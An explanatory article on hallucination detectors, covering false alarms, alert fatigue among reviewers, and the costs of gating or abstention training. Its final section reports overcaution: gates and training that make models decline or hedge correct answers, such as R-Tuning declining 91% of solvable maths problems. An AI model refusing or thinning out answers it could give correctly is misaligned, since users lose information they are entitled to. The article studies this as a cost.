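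Some of the inferences that Vachhani and colleagues accept are debatable. One note included the line "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", although the doctor had not mentioned a referral. The second judge passed it because the advice is medically standard. But a medical note is also a record of what the doctor decided, and the doctor had not decided this. Fox and colleagues counted advice in a note as an error if the doctor had not given it in the consultation. The new RAGTruth annotation is even stricter about inference, with 621 of its 3,540 added error spans labeled "Inference Stated as Fact".

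Written rules do not settle every case. The second judge had instructions to flag any test that nobody had mentioned. Yet Vachhani and colleagues list a blood test for a patient with classic diabetes symptoms among the literal judge's false positives, because guidelines call for the test.

Asking clinicians is of limited help. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates that Fox and colleagues' panel had rated important but rejected. They didn't know the panel's verdicts, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that the panel was too strict. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to accept anything presented as a possible error. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

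Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation tools, conclude that neither standard is the correct one and that an error rate means little unless readers know which instrument produced it. That is a sound rule for reading published figures, but an operator still has to choose a standard, and the choice should depend on what a flag will trigger. A doctor about to sign a note might want a flag on a referral that nobody discussed, but blocking the whole note over it would do more harm than good. The clinic, law firm or other party responsible for the finished text is better placed than the detector's vendor to choose the standard, and should do so before anyone labels the test data.

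In the cardiology audit, the detector's precision depends on what counts as an error. Precision over all 606 flags is 47% if only contradictions of the current guidelines count. It rises to 61% if the 87 flagged claims that followed another source or edition count too.

### Checking each flag again

Once an operator has settled the definition, a second check can remove many of the remaining false alarms. HaluGate, a detector from the open-source project vLLM, uses one. vLLM's blog post *Token-Level Truth* explains the detector's steps with an example in which a user asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower was built. The chatbot queries a database, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but it answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

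Before the chatbot answers, a small classifier decides whether the question calls for facts. A request for a poem about autumn skips all further checks, which prevents a warning that the poem contains unsupported claims. The classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation examples. When it mistakes a factual question for a non-factual one, nothing checks the answer. According to *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a later paper on the system, 40% to 60% of queries skip the checks in practice.

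For the Eiffel Tower question, a token classifier takes the database result, the question and the answer, and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. HaluGate keeps tokens whose probability is above a threshold, 0.8 by default, and joins adjacent ones into spans. Here it flags "1950" and "500 meters".

An entailment model then compares each flagged span with the database result and assigns one of three labels. If the source supports the span, HaluGate treats the flag as a false alarm and drops it. If the source contradicts the span, as it does for both spans in the example, HaluGate reports an error. If the source neither supports nor contradicts it, HaluGate reports the span as unverifiable. An operator can therefore block answers that contain contradictions and only log unverifiable spans, so that users still receive an answer when it includes a true statement missing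 from the source.

On its own, the token classifier makes many errors, with an F1 score of 59% for hallucinated text. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false. The post gives no accuracy figure for the two models together, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The improvement is limited, though, because the entailment model checks only the spans that the classifier has flagged, so it cannot recover hallucinations that the classifier missed. Even a perfect filter, which removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, would raise F1 only to about 69%.

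HaluGate's second model typically adds about 18 milliseconds to an answer. A second check examines only the flagged statements, so it can be much slower and more expensive than the first.

The gain is easy to calculate. In the earlier example with 2% of statements wrong, the detector made 18 catches and raised 98 false alarms. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real errors it sees and 20% of the false alarms:

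- catches left: 0.95 × 18 = 17.1
- false alarms left: 0.20 × 98 = 19.6
- precision: 17.1 / (17.1 + 19.6) = 47%, up from 16%

With the second check, reviewers read about 37 flags instead of 116, but the system misses roughly one more false statement. Together, the two checks perform like a single detector with 85.5% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

If the second check keeps a share *a* of the catches and a share *b* of the false alarms, it multiplies the ratio of catches to false alarms by *a*/*b*. In the example, this factor is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. As with a single detector, removing false alarms helps precision more than keeping extra catches. Halving *b* to 10% would bring precision to 64%, while raising *a* to 100% would bring it to only 48%.

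### When both checks make the same mistake

The calculation depends on *b*, which is easy to underestimate. A vendor may truthfully report that its checker wrongly flags 20% of correct statements in a random sample. When the checker is used second, the only correct statements it receives are those the first check wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be harder than average. If the first check flagged a true statement because the supporting passage was missing, a second check that uses the same passages will probably flag it too.

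In a simple model of the effect, some share of the 98 false alarms has a cause that always misleads both checks. The second check keeps 20% of the other false alarms and, as before, 95% of the real errors.

| False alarms that mislead both checks | Catches left | False alarms left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 17.1 | 19.6 | 47% |
| 25% | 17.1 | 39.2 | 30% |
| 50% | 17.1 | 58.8 | 23% |
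| 100% | 17.1 | 98.0 | 15% |

If a quarter of the false alarms have a cause that affects both checks, the second check leaves twice as many false alarms as it would if the checks' errors were independent. In the last row, the second check makes the results slightly worse because it occasionally discards a correct flag and removes no false alarms.

The cardiology study measured the effect of a second check by having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judge all 606 flags again with the same prompt and retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 upheld the flags on 234 of the 284 real errors (82%), but also on 149 of the 322 false alarms (46%). Precision rose from 47% to 61%. A second check with these rates would reduce the 18 catches and 98 false alarms to about 15 and 45, a precision of only 25%.

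Even this modest filter would have prevented some errors. The cardiology system rewrote the claims it flagged and introduced errors into 44 of them. GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 20 of those 44.

Majority voting among similar checkers has the same weakness. The cardiology researchers ran the checker with four ways of retrieving passages. Of the distinct claims that at least one version flagged, 37% were real errors. Requiring at least three versions to flag a claim raised that share to 51%, but lost 21 of the 59 real errors.

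A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first or tests for something different. A wider search addresses missing passages, Vachhani and colleagues' knowledge base addresses unfamiliar drug names, and HalluDetect's severity prompt addresses courtesies. HaluGate's entailment model performs a somewhat different test from its token classifier, but both use the same database result and both are versions of ModernBERT, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

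An operator can find out how much a second check will help by having people label a few hundred flags from the first check, then running the second check on the same flags. Unlike accuracy on a general benchmark, this measures *a* and *b* directly, including the effect of any mistakes the two checks share.

A second check that reviews only flagged statements cannot improve recall. To catch errors the first check missed, it must also read the unflagged statements, which costs more and brings new false alarms. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 claims that the first checker had accepted and disputed 11. A clinician who did not know the verdicts found errors in 3 of those 11, and in 2 of a sample of 89 claims that GPT-5.4 had accepted. Errors were much more common among the disputed claims, though 8 of the 11 were correct.

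## What false alarms do to the people who review them

Clearing a false alarm takes time, and reviewers who have cleared many respond less readily to later flags, even correct ones. A reader who believes a false alarm loses confidence in a true statement.

The time spent on false alarms is easy to estimate. In the earlier example, where 2% of statements were wrong, the detector caught 18 errors and raised 98 false alarms per 1,000 statements. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open the source and clear a flag, the false alarms take more than three hours, or about 11 minutes for each error found. The other two effects are harder to measure, and most of the evidence on the weaker response comes from alarms unrelated to language models.

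### Why a sensible reviewer dismisses real errors

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why reviewers respond less to flags when most of them are wrong. It treats the reviewer's impression of a flagged statement as a number *x*, which is higher the more the statement looks like an error. Values for correct statements are scattered around 0 and values for real errors around *d′*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a cut-off *c* and treat everything above it as an error.

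The best cut-off depends on how often flags are right. If *q* is the precision of the flags, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should act when a real error is the likelier explanation of *x*. For bell-shaped distributions, this gives

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) / *d′*

When half of the flags are correct, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies midway between the two groups. The cut-off is higher when most flags are false. The table assumes *d′* = 2, which describes a quick look that is right 84% of the time when half of the flags are correct.

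| Precision of the flags | Best cut-off | Real errors dismissed | False alarms acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 69% | 0.60 | 8% | 27% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 16% | 1.83 | 43% | 3% |
| 7% | 2.29 | 62% | 1% |

When only 16% of a detector's flags are real errors, a rested, careful reviewer still dismisses 43% of the real errors it flags. If the detector has 90% recall, it and the reviewer together catch about 51% of all errors.

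A reviewer who checks carefully (*d′* = 4) would dismiss only 6% of the real errors at the same precision, but would take longer and spend most of the extra time on false alarms. If missing an error is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary correction, the best cut-off for a quick look falls to 0.68, and the reviewer dismisses about 9% of the real errors.

The model also implies that reviewers can keep dismissing too many alerts after the detector improves. Suppose the operator adds a second check that raises precision from 16% to 69%. Until the reviewers notice and lower their cut-off, they will still dismiss 43% of the real errors, rather than the 8% they would dismiss with the lower cut-off.

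### Alarms in the laboratory

People do respond less to unreliable alarms, though not quite as the formula prescribes. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding hand-eye task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of them or to none.

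Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Matching also misses a quarter of the real events.

Reviewers of text can usually check a flag, so experiments that let participants check alarms are more relevant. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty products, so the alarm's precision ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants earned money for correct decisions and also had other tasks.

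In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. They responded to nearly all alarms when precision was 70% or 90%, but to only about 16% when it was 10%. The averages looked like probability matching, but many individuals behaved differently. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. An average response rate can therefore hide that some reviewers ignore almost all flags.

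In the second experiment, participants could check the product's true state, but doing so took time from another task. They ignored alarms much less often, and checking was the most common response at every precision from 10% to 70%. Doubling the effort of a check hardly changed this. But in the fourth experiment, participants whose workload was increased by a further task ignored most alarms at 10% precision, although checking was still their most common response at 30% and 50%.

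These results are fairly encouraging for a reviewer who has a short queue and can open the source in one click, but less so for an editor on deadline or a doctor who reads flagged notes between patients.

False alarms can also make an aid worse than no aid. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm went off in all 40 out-of-range trials but also in 32 of the 40 normal ones. The fourth group's alarm never went off in a normal trial but missed 32 of the out-of-range ones. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials.

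| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

The students with many false alarms did significantly worse on both measures than those with no alarm, while those with many misses did not differ significantly from the no-alarm group. When a true alarm sounded, students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They eventually confirmed 93% of the true alarms, so they lost mainly time on those. But they also accepted 35% of the false alarms, despite responding more slowly.

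Dixon and colleagues tested whether false alarms also change what people do while the alarm is silent. The students with many false alarms also steered worse before any alarm sounded, presumably because they were watching the gauge. In theory, false alarms should reduce only what psychologists call compliance (acting on an alarm), not reliance (taking no action while it is silent). Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, though they hadn't designed their experiments to detect this. If the effect is real, false flags may lead reviewers to reread unflagged text as well, which takes more time but could catch some of the detector's misses.

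Dixon's groups had only eight students each, and failures occurred in half of the trials. The size of the harm could be quite different for a reviewer who sees one real error in fifty statements.

### What doctors do with drug alerts

Hospitals have used such alerts in daily work the longest. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and may show a warning. The doctor can accept the warning or override it.

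Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For drug interaction warnings, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), also a meta-analysis, found a rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The spread matters more than the averages because hospitals use different software, settings and rules about which alerts to show.

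An override rate of 90% could come from exhausted doctors who dismiss alerts indiscriminately, or from attentive doctors who correctly dismiss alerts from software that is wrong nine times in ten. High override rates therefore don't, on their own, establish alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many uninformative alerts, although commentators often cite them as evidence of it.

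Several of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review had pharmacists or doctors judge whether each override was appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied greatly by type of alert. In one study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, a large difference between two types of alert did not show up in the override rates. Doctors overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but the judges found 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

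Even the clinicians who override the most alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care, from a system whose designers had already removed many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate and the other 158 inappropriate, including 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

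Overrides can also depend on facts the software doesn't properly account for. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such a drug before, and the published counts imply only about 4% for everyone else. Doctors who had simply stopped reading the alerts could not have distinguished so sharply between the two groups. Overridden alerts had a slightly higher average number of alert instances than accepted ones (2.23 against 2.01), which might look like fatigue, but the yearly override rate showed no steady rise, staying between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024.

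### How to tell fatigue from good judgement

Researchers don't agree on how to measure alert fatigue, and most don't try to measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of it. That measure was the number of alerts, which shows the burden on doctors but not how they react. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

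Ray and colleagues propose a better measure of fatigue, based on a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it does separate fatigue from the correct dismissal of false alarms. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 98 false alarms and acts on all 18 real errors has a high dismissal rate but is not fatigued. If the same reviewer acts on only 10 of 18 real errors a few months later, their performance has declined, and fatigue may be the cause.

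An operator of a hallucination detector could measure how false alarms affect reviewers by adding flagged statements with known errors to the review queue, at a low and constant rate, and tracking how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors have to resemble natural ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

The remedy for ignored flags depends on why reviewers ignore them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. Under cognitive overload, the reviewer has too much work and must spend effort separating useful alerts from useless ones. Under desensitization, the reviewer stops noticing an alert after seeing it many times. Signal detection theory adds a third possibility, that the reviewer notices the flag but discounts it for good reason. A shorter queue helps with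 overload, and removing repeated alerts helps with desensitization. But a reviewer who has correctly concluded that the flags are usually wrong will keep discounting them after either change unless precision also improves.

Interviews suggest that this third group exists. One hospital worker quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the local alerts because the staff didn't rely on them. Such a person would have a very high override rate and no sign of exhaustion, but the alerts would still be useless to them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* includes interviews with 15 clinicians at a Boston hospital. One often disagreed with the warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and couldn't recall ever catching a new case because of it. Another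 found false positives tolerable for more serious conditions, which fits the earlier calculation, where the cut-off is lower when missing an error does more harm.

### How far this carries over to text

People who review hallucination flags probably respond to fewer of them when the detector's precision is low, because anyone should give less weight to an unreliable warning, and the same pattern appears in students, doctors and computer security staff. The numbers from those groups are a less reliable guide to how much reviewers' responses will change.

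Manzey and colleagues tested precision only as low as 10%, but detectors of rare hallucinations can do worse. The fine-tuned peer-review detector's precision was 7.4%. In security, the share of correct alerts can be far smaller. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Analysts who face this many false alarms use rules to suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the tool's severity score. Hallucination reviewers with long queues could easily do the same, for example by reading only flags with scores above 0.9.

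Reviewers may become desensitized to hallucination flags more slowly than doctors do to drug alerts, because a drug alert often repeats word for word, while each flag concerns a new sentence. A reviewer can also normally settle a groundedness flag by reading the source, whereas a doctor may have no quick way to find out whether a drug combination will harm a particular patient. But checking a legal citation or a medical claim may take minutes, much longer than the laboratory checks took, so Manzey and colleagues' finding that doubling the effort made little difference may not hold for checks that long.

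Most of the participants above also knew that their job was to handle alarms, whereas many people who see hallucination warnings are ordinary readers who want an answer and have no duty to check anything. These readers rarely learn whether a warning was right, so they may never see enough evidence to work out how reliable the warnings are. Experiments with text are a better guide to how they respond.

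### Readers who see a wrong verdict

The best evidence on readers comes from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, PNAS, 2024), a randomized experiment in which a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open the ChatGPT fact-checks.

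ChatGPT had a high recall of 90%. It judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false and was unsure about the other two. But it also called 4 of the 20 true headlines false, a false positive rate of 20%, and it was unsure about 13 and confirmed only 3. Because half of the headlines were false, 18 of its 22 flags (82%) were right, a higher precision than most detectors would have in practice.

Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines gave readers no measurable benefit. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see the verdicts than in the control group. The confidence interval runs from 10 points lower to 0.9 points higher, so the true effect may be zero, but a large benefit is unlikely. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

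Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 19. Belief in the two false headlines for which ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took the absence of a clear "false" as mild support.

Human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points and barely changed belief in false ones. Readers in this experiment seem to have been too suspicious of true news, so they needed confirmation more than warnings. A detector that only flags errors can't provide that confirmation, and each false alarm makes such readers even more suspicious of true claims.

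In the group that could choose whether to open ChatGPT's verdicts, those who did were 17 points less likely to believe the mislabelled true headlines than those who did not. This comparison is weaker evidence because people who open a fact-check may already doubt the headline.

It is unclear how much of this applies today. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model that often lacked information about recent events, and the result about false alarms comes from four headlines. A current model with web search would probably mislabel fewer true headlines and so harm fewer readers, but each false alarm might still do as much harm. Readers might even trust a wrong verdict more if the system is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the same data to study how to combine human and AI judgements, so it is not a replication. It reports an accuracy of 52% for ChatGPT because it counts uncertain verdicts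 as errors.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or explanations from a language model. People worked faster with the explanations but relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. A detector that gives a fluent reason for each flag may therefore save reviewers time on real errors but also make its false alarms more persuasive.

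### What highlights do to trust

Many tools colour the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving a verdict. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared six ways of showing factuality scores in an online survey. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its score, and they trusted the model more with it than with plain text. Source references also raised trust but did not make it easier to judge whether the response was accurate.

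A rise in trust is good only if the text deserves it. To test whether flags help, an experiment needs true statements that are wrongly flagged and false statements that are not flagged, and it has to measure what people believe. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images on social media, paired both human-made and AI-made images with both true and false claims, and showed one group incorrect labels. If all the human-made images had carried true claims and all the AI-made ones false claims, the study could not have distinguished better judgement from blind obedience to the label. Readers of hallucination flags may similarly confuse "not in the source" with "false".

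Visible signs of error can help when they are real. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on incorrect answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. The paper suggests using software to find and highlight such contradictions. These flags seem promising because the reader can see both halves of the contradiction on the screen and dismiss a false alarm in seconds. However, they will not catch errors in consistent answers.

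*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of user studies, separates skepticism, verification and reliance. The distinction is useful here because a highlight can make readers doubt a sentence without leading them to check it. When the flag is false, checking takes a minute, but readers who move on without checking are left doubting a correct statement.

### Trusting what the detector did not flag

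Trusting a detector too much is also dangerous. Readers who believe it catches everything stop checking the text it didn't flag, so its misses go through. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognized source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support.

Partial highlighting encourages this mistake. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring short stretches of text, warns that a user may assume the unhighlighted text has passed a check. The risk is greatest for the model's most confident mistakes, which it repeats in every sample, because detectors based on repeated sampling tend to leave them unhighlighted.

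Confidence shading doesn't fully solve the problem. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the facts it uses in its reasoning, and its appendix warns that highlights may fool users into accepting wrong answers. As a remedy, *HoT* had a second model rate each highlight. The second model gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in correct ones. But it also gave high confidence to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of those highlights would still look reliable to a reader.

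Skipping a single unflagged statement is often reasonable. In the example with 2% of statements wrong and 90% recall, 2 of the 884 unflagged statements are wrong, or about one in 440. But with lower recall, checking only flagged statements can leave more errors than reading carefully without a detector. Suppose there are 20 errors, and a careful reader without a detector would find 12, leaving 8. A detector with 50% recall flags 10 of the errors, so a reader who checks only the flags leaves at least 10.

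Workload makes this worse. When green lights in Manzey and colleagues' plant were right 93% of the time, participants with fewer tasks checked about 40% of them, while those with an extra task checked about 9%. A heavier workload thus leads people to accept the absence of an alarm without checking, as well as to ignore unreliable alarms.

*SpanUQ* recommends that an interface state plainly that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and avoid visual conventions that suggest otherwise. A green tick beside every unflagged sentence would be the worst choice. It is less clear whether a written notice changes behaviour for long. Dixon and colleagues told one group of students in advance that its alarm would miss failures, and the group caught 95% of those it missed. But that alarm missed four failures in five, so the students were constantly reminded to watch the gauge. A reader who meets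 one unflagged error in several hundred statements gets almost no such reminders.

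## How aggressive detection makes models refuse and hedge

Many detectors send their flags straight to a program that withholds or edits the answer, or to a training process that changes the model, without a reviewer checking them. When a flag is a false alarm, the user loses part or all of a correct answer.

### One correct answer on three routes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine, and it replies: "On 14 May 1796 Jenner inoculated James Phipps, aged eight, with matter from a cowpox sore on the hand of Sarah Nelmes, a milkmaid. In July he exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill." The answer makes about seven claims, all correct. A groundedness detector flags the milkmaid's name because the retrieved article does not mention her.

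A gate blocks any answer that contains a flag, so the user loses the six claims the detector accepted along with the one it flagged. (A search engine that withholds its AI answer can at least show links instead.)

An editor changes only the flagged claim. It can delete the milkmaid's name, which leaves six of the seven claims, or soften it to "possibly Sarah Nelmes", which keeps the name but makes readers doubt a true statement. Some editors use conformal methods, which derive a cut-off from labelled examples, to choose which claims to delete.

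If a developer rewards a model during training for answers that the detector passes, the model gradually makes fewer statements of the kind the detector flags. A later version might reply, "Jenner showed in the 1790s that cowpox protects against smallpox." This is true and hard to flag, but it doesn't explain how he tested the vaccine. The operator has no record of the omission because the detector didn't flag or block anything.

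False alarms make a gate discard far more correct content than an editor does. In the earlier example with a 5% false positive rate per claim, a gate would block 30% of fully correct seven-claim answers, while an editor would remove 5% of their claims.

### How to measure the loss

An evaluator can ask the same questions with and without the detector and sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. The table uses invented results for 100 questions.

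| | Without detector | With detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Declined | 10 | 50 |
| Share of questions answered | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 67% | 80% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 33% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 17% |

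People use each of the measures in the last three rows as "the hallucination rate". All three fell, and accuracy among the answers given rose, but users lost a third of the correct answers. The over-refusal rate measures this loss as the share of questions the model could have answered correctly but declined to answer, here 20 of 60.

An evaluator can easily check whether a model behind a gate could have answered a question by looking at what the gate withheld. With a retrained model, the result depends on how "could have answered" is defined. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge only if none was right. By that standard, a model "knows" an answer that it gets right once in 256 attempts, and few users would miss such an answer. Requiring more than half of the samples to be right would give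 a lower and more meaningful count of lost answers.

Long answers need another measure, detail retained, which is the number of correct claims in the final answer divided by the number in the original. Removing the milkmaid's name from the Jenner answer leaves 6 of its 7 correct claims, or 86%.

### A gate tested on four models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple gate on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains. The table shows the results as shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores. Its last two columns show the gate's false positive rate and recall.

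| Model | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% | 33% |

The gate had less effect on Claude Opus 4.5, probably because that model already declined about a third of the questions without it.

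For GPT-5, the gate removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. It removed more wrong answers than right ones because SimpleQA is hard and nearly half of GPT-5's answers were wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong, a gate with the same detection and false-alarm rates would remove about 3 wrong answers and 13 right ones per 100. In practice it would probably remove fewer right answers, since models tend to repeat the same answer on easy questions.

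### What a wrong answer should cost

With this gate, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so anyone who judges the model by accuracy alone would reject the gate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring is a main reason hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has no chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

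They propose to announce a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the announced threshold.

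| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

Under the same rule, a false alarm loses 1 point by withholding a right answer, while withholding a wrong answer saves *t*/(1 − *t*) points. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's gate therefore raises the score at any threshold *t* above about 0.19. In the example where only 5% of answers are wrong, it raises the score only when *t* is above about 0.80.

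Telling the models about the penalty changed their behavior. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule, and to 0.30 when Kalai and colleagues added the gate. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were so overconfident without the gate that they scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model could follow announced thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how much certainty an ordinary question requires. A single threshold also ignores differences in how much harm errors do. In the 2026 paper's examples, a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and overstating the capacity on a sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. The three categories also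 leave no room for hedged answers, partly correct answers, or clarifying questions. A long biography with one wrong date would count as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented.

Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary threshold helps if it is included in the question. One model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas when penalties are hidden, developers have to guess which trade-off the evaluator wants. This is a good argument for fairer tests, but it is less certain that fairer tests would reduce hallucinations. The experiment shows only that the new scoring would favour the gate, not that laboratories would change their training in response.

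### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A right answer gets +1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. The method samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, training favours the abstention, whereas a binary reward, which gives −1 to both, favours neither.

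Wei and colleagues tested both rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with retrieved documents and four sets of questions. The original model got 38% of questions right and 54% wrong. The binary reward raised right answers to 52% but left 48% wrong, because the model almost stopped abstaining. With TruthRL, the model got 44% right and 19% wrong. Both figures were better than the original model's, but the share of right answers was 8 percentage points lower than with the binary reward.

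Without retrieved documents, abstention did reduce the share of right answers. With TruthRL, Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, went from 23% right and 61% wrong to 19% right and 13% wrong. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. It cut Qwen's wrong answers to 11%, so it would rank above TruthRL on hallucination rate alone, but it left only 10% right.

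R-Tuning did far more damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions used in training. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model declined to answer 91% of the problems, most of which it could have solved. TruthRL's model got 84.6% right on the same test.

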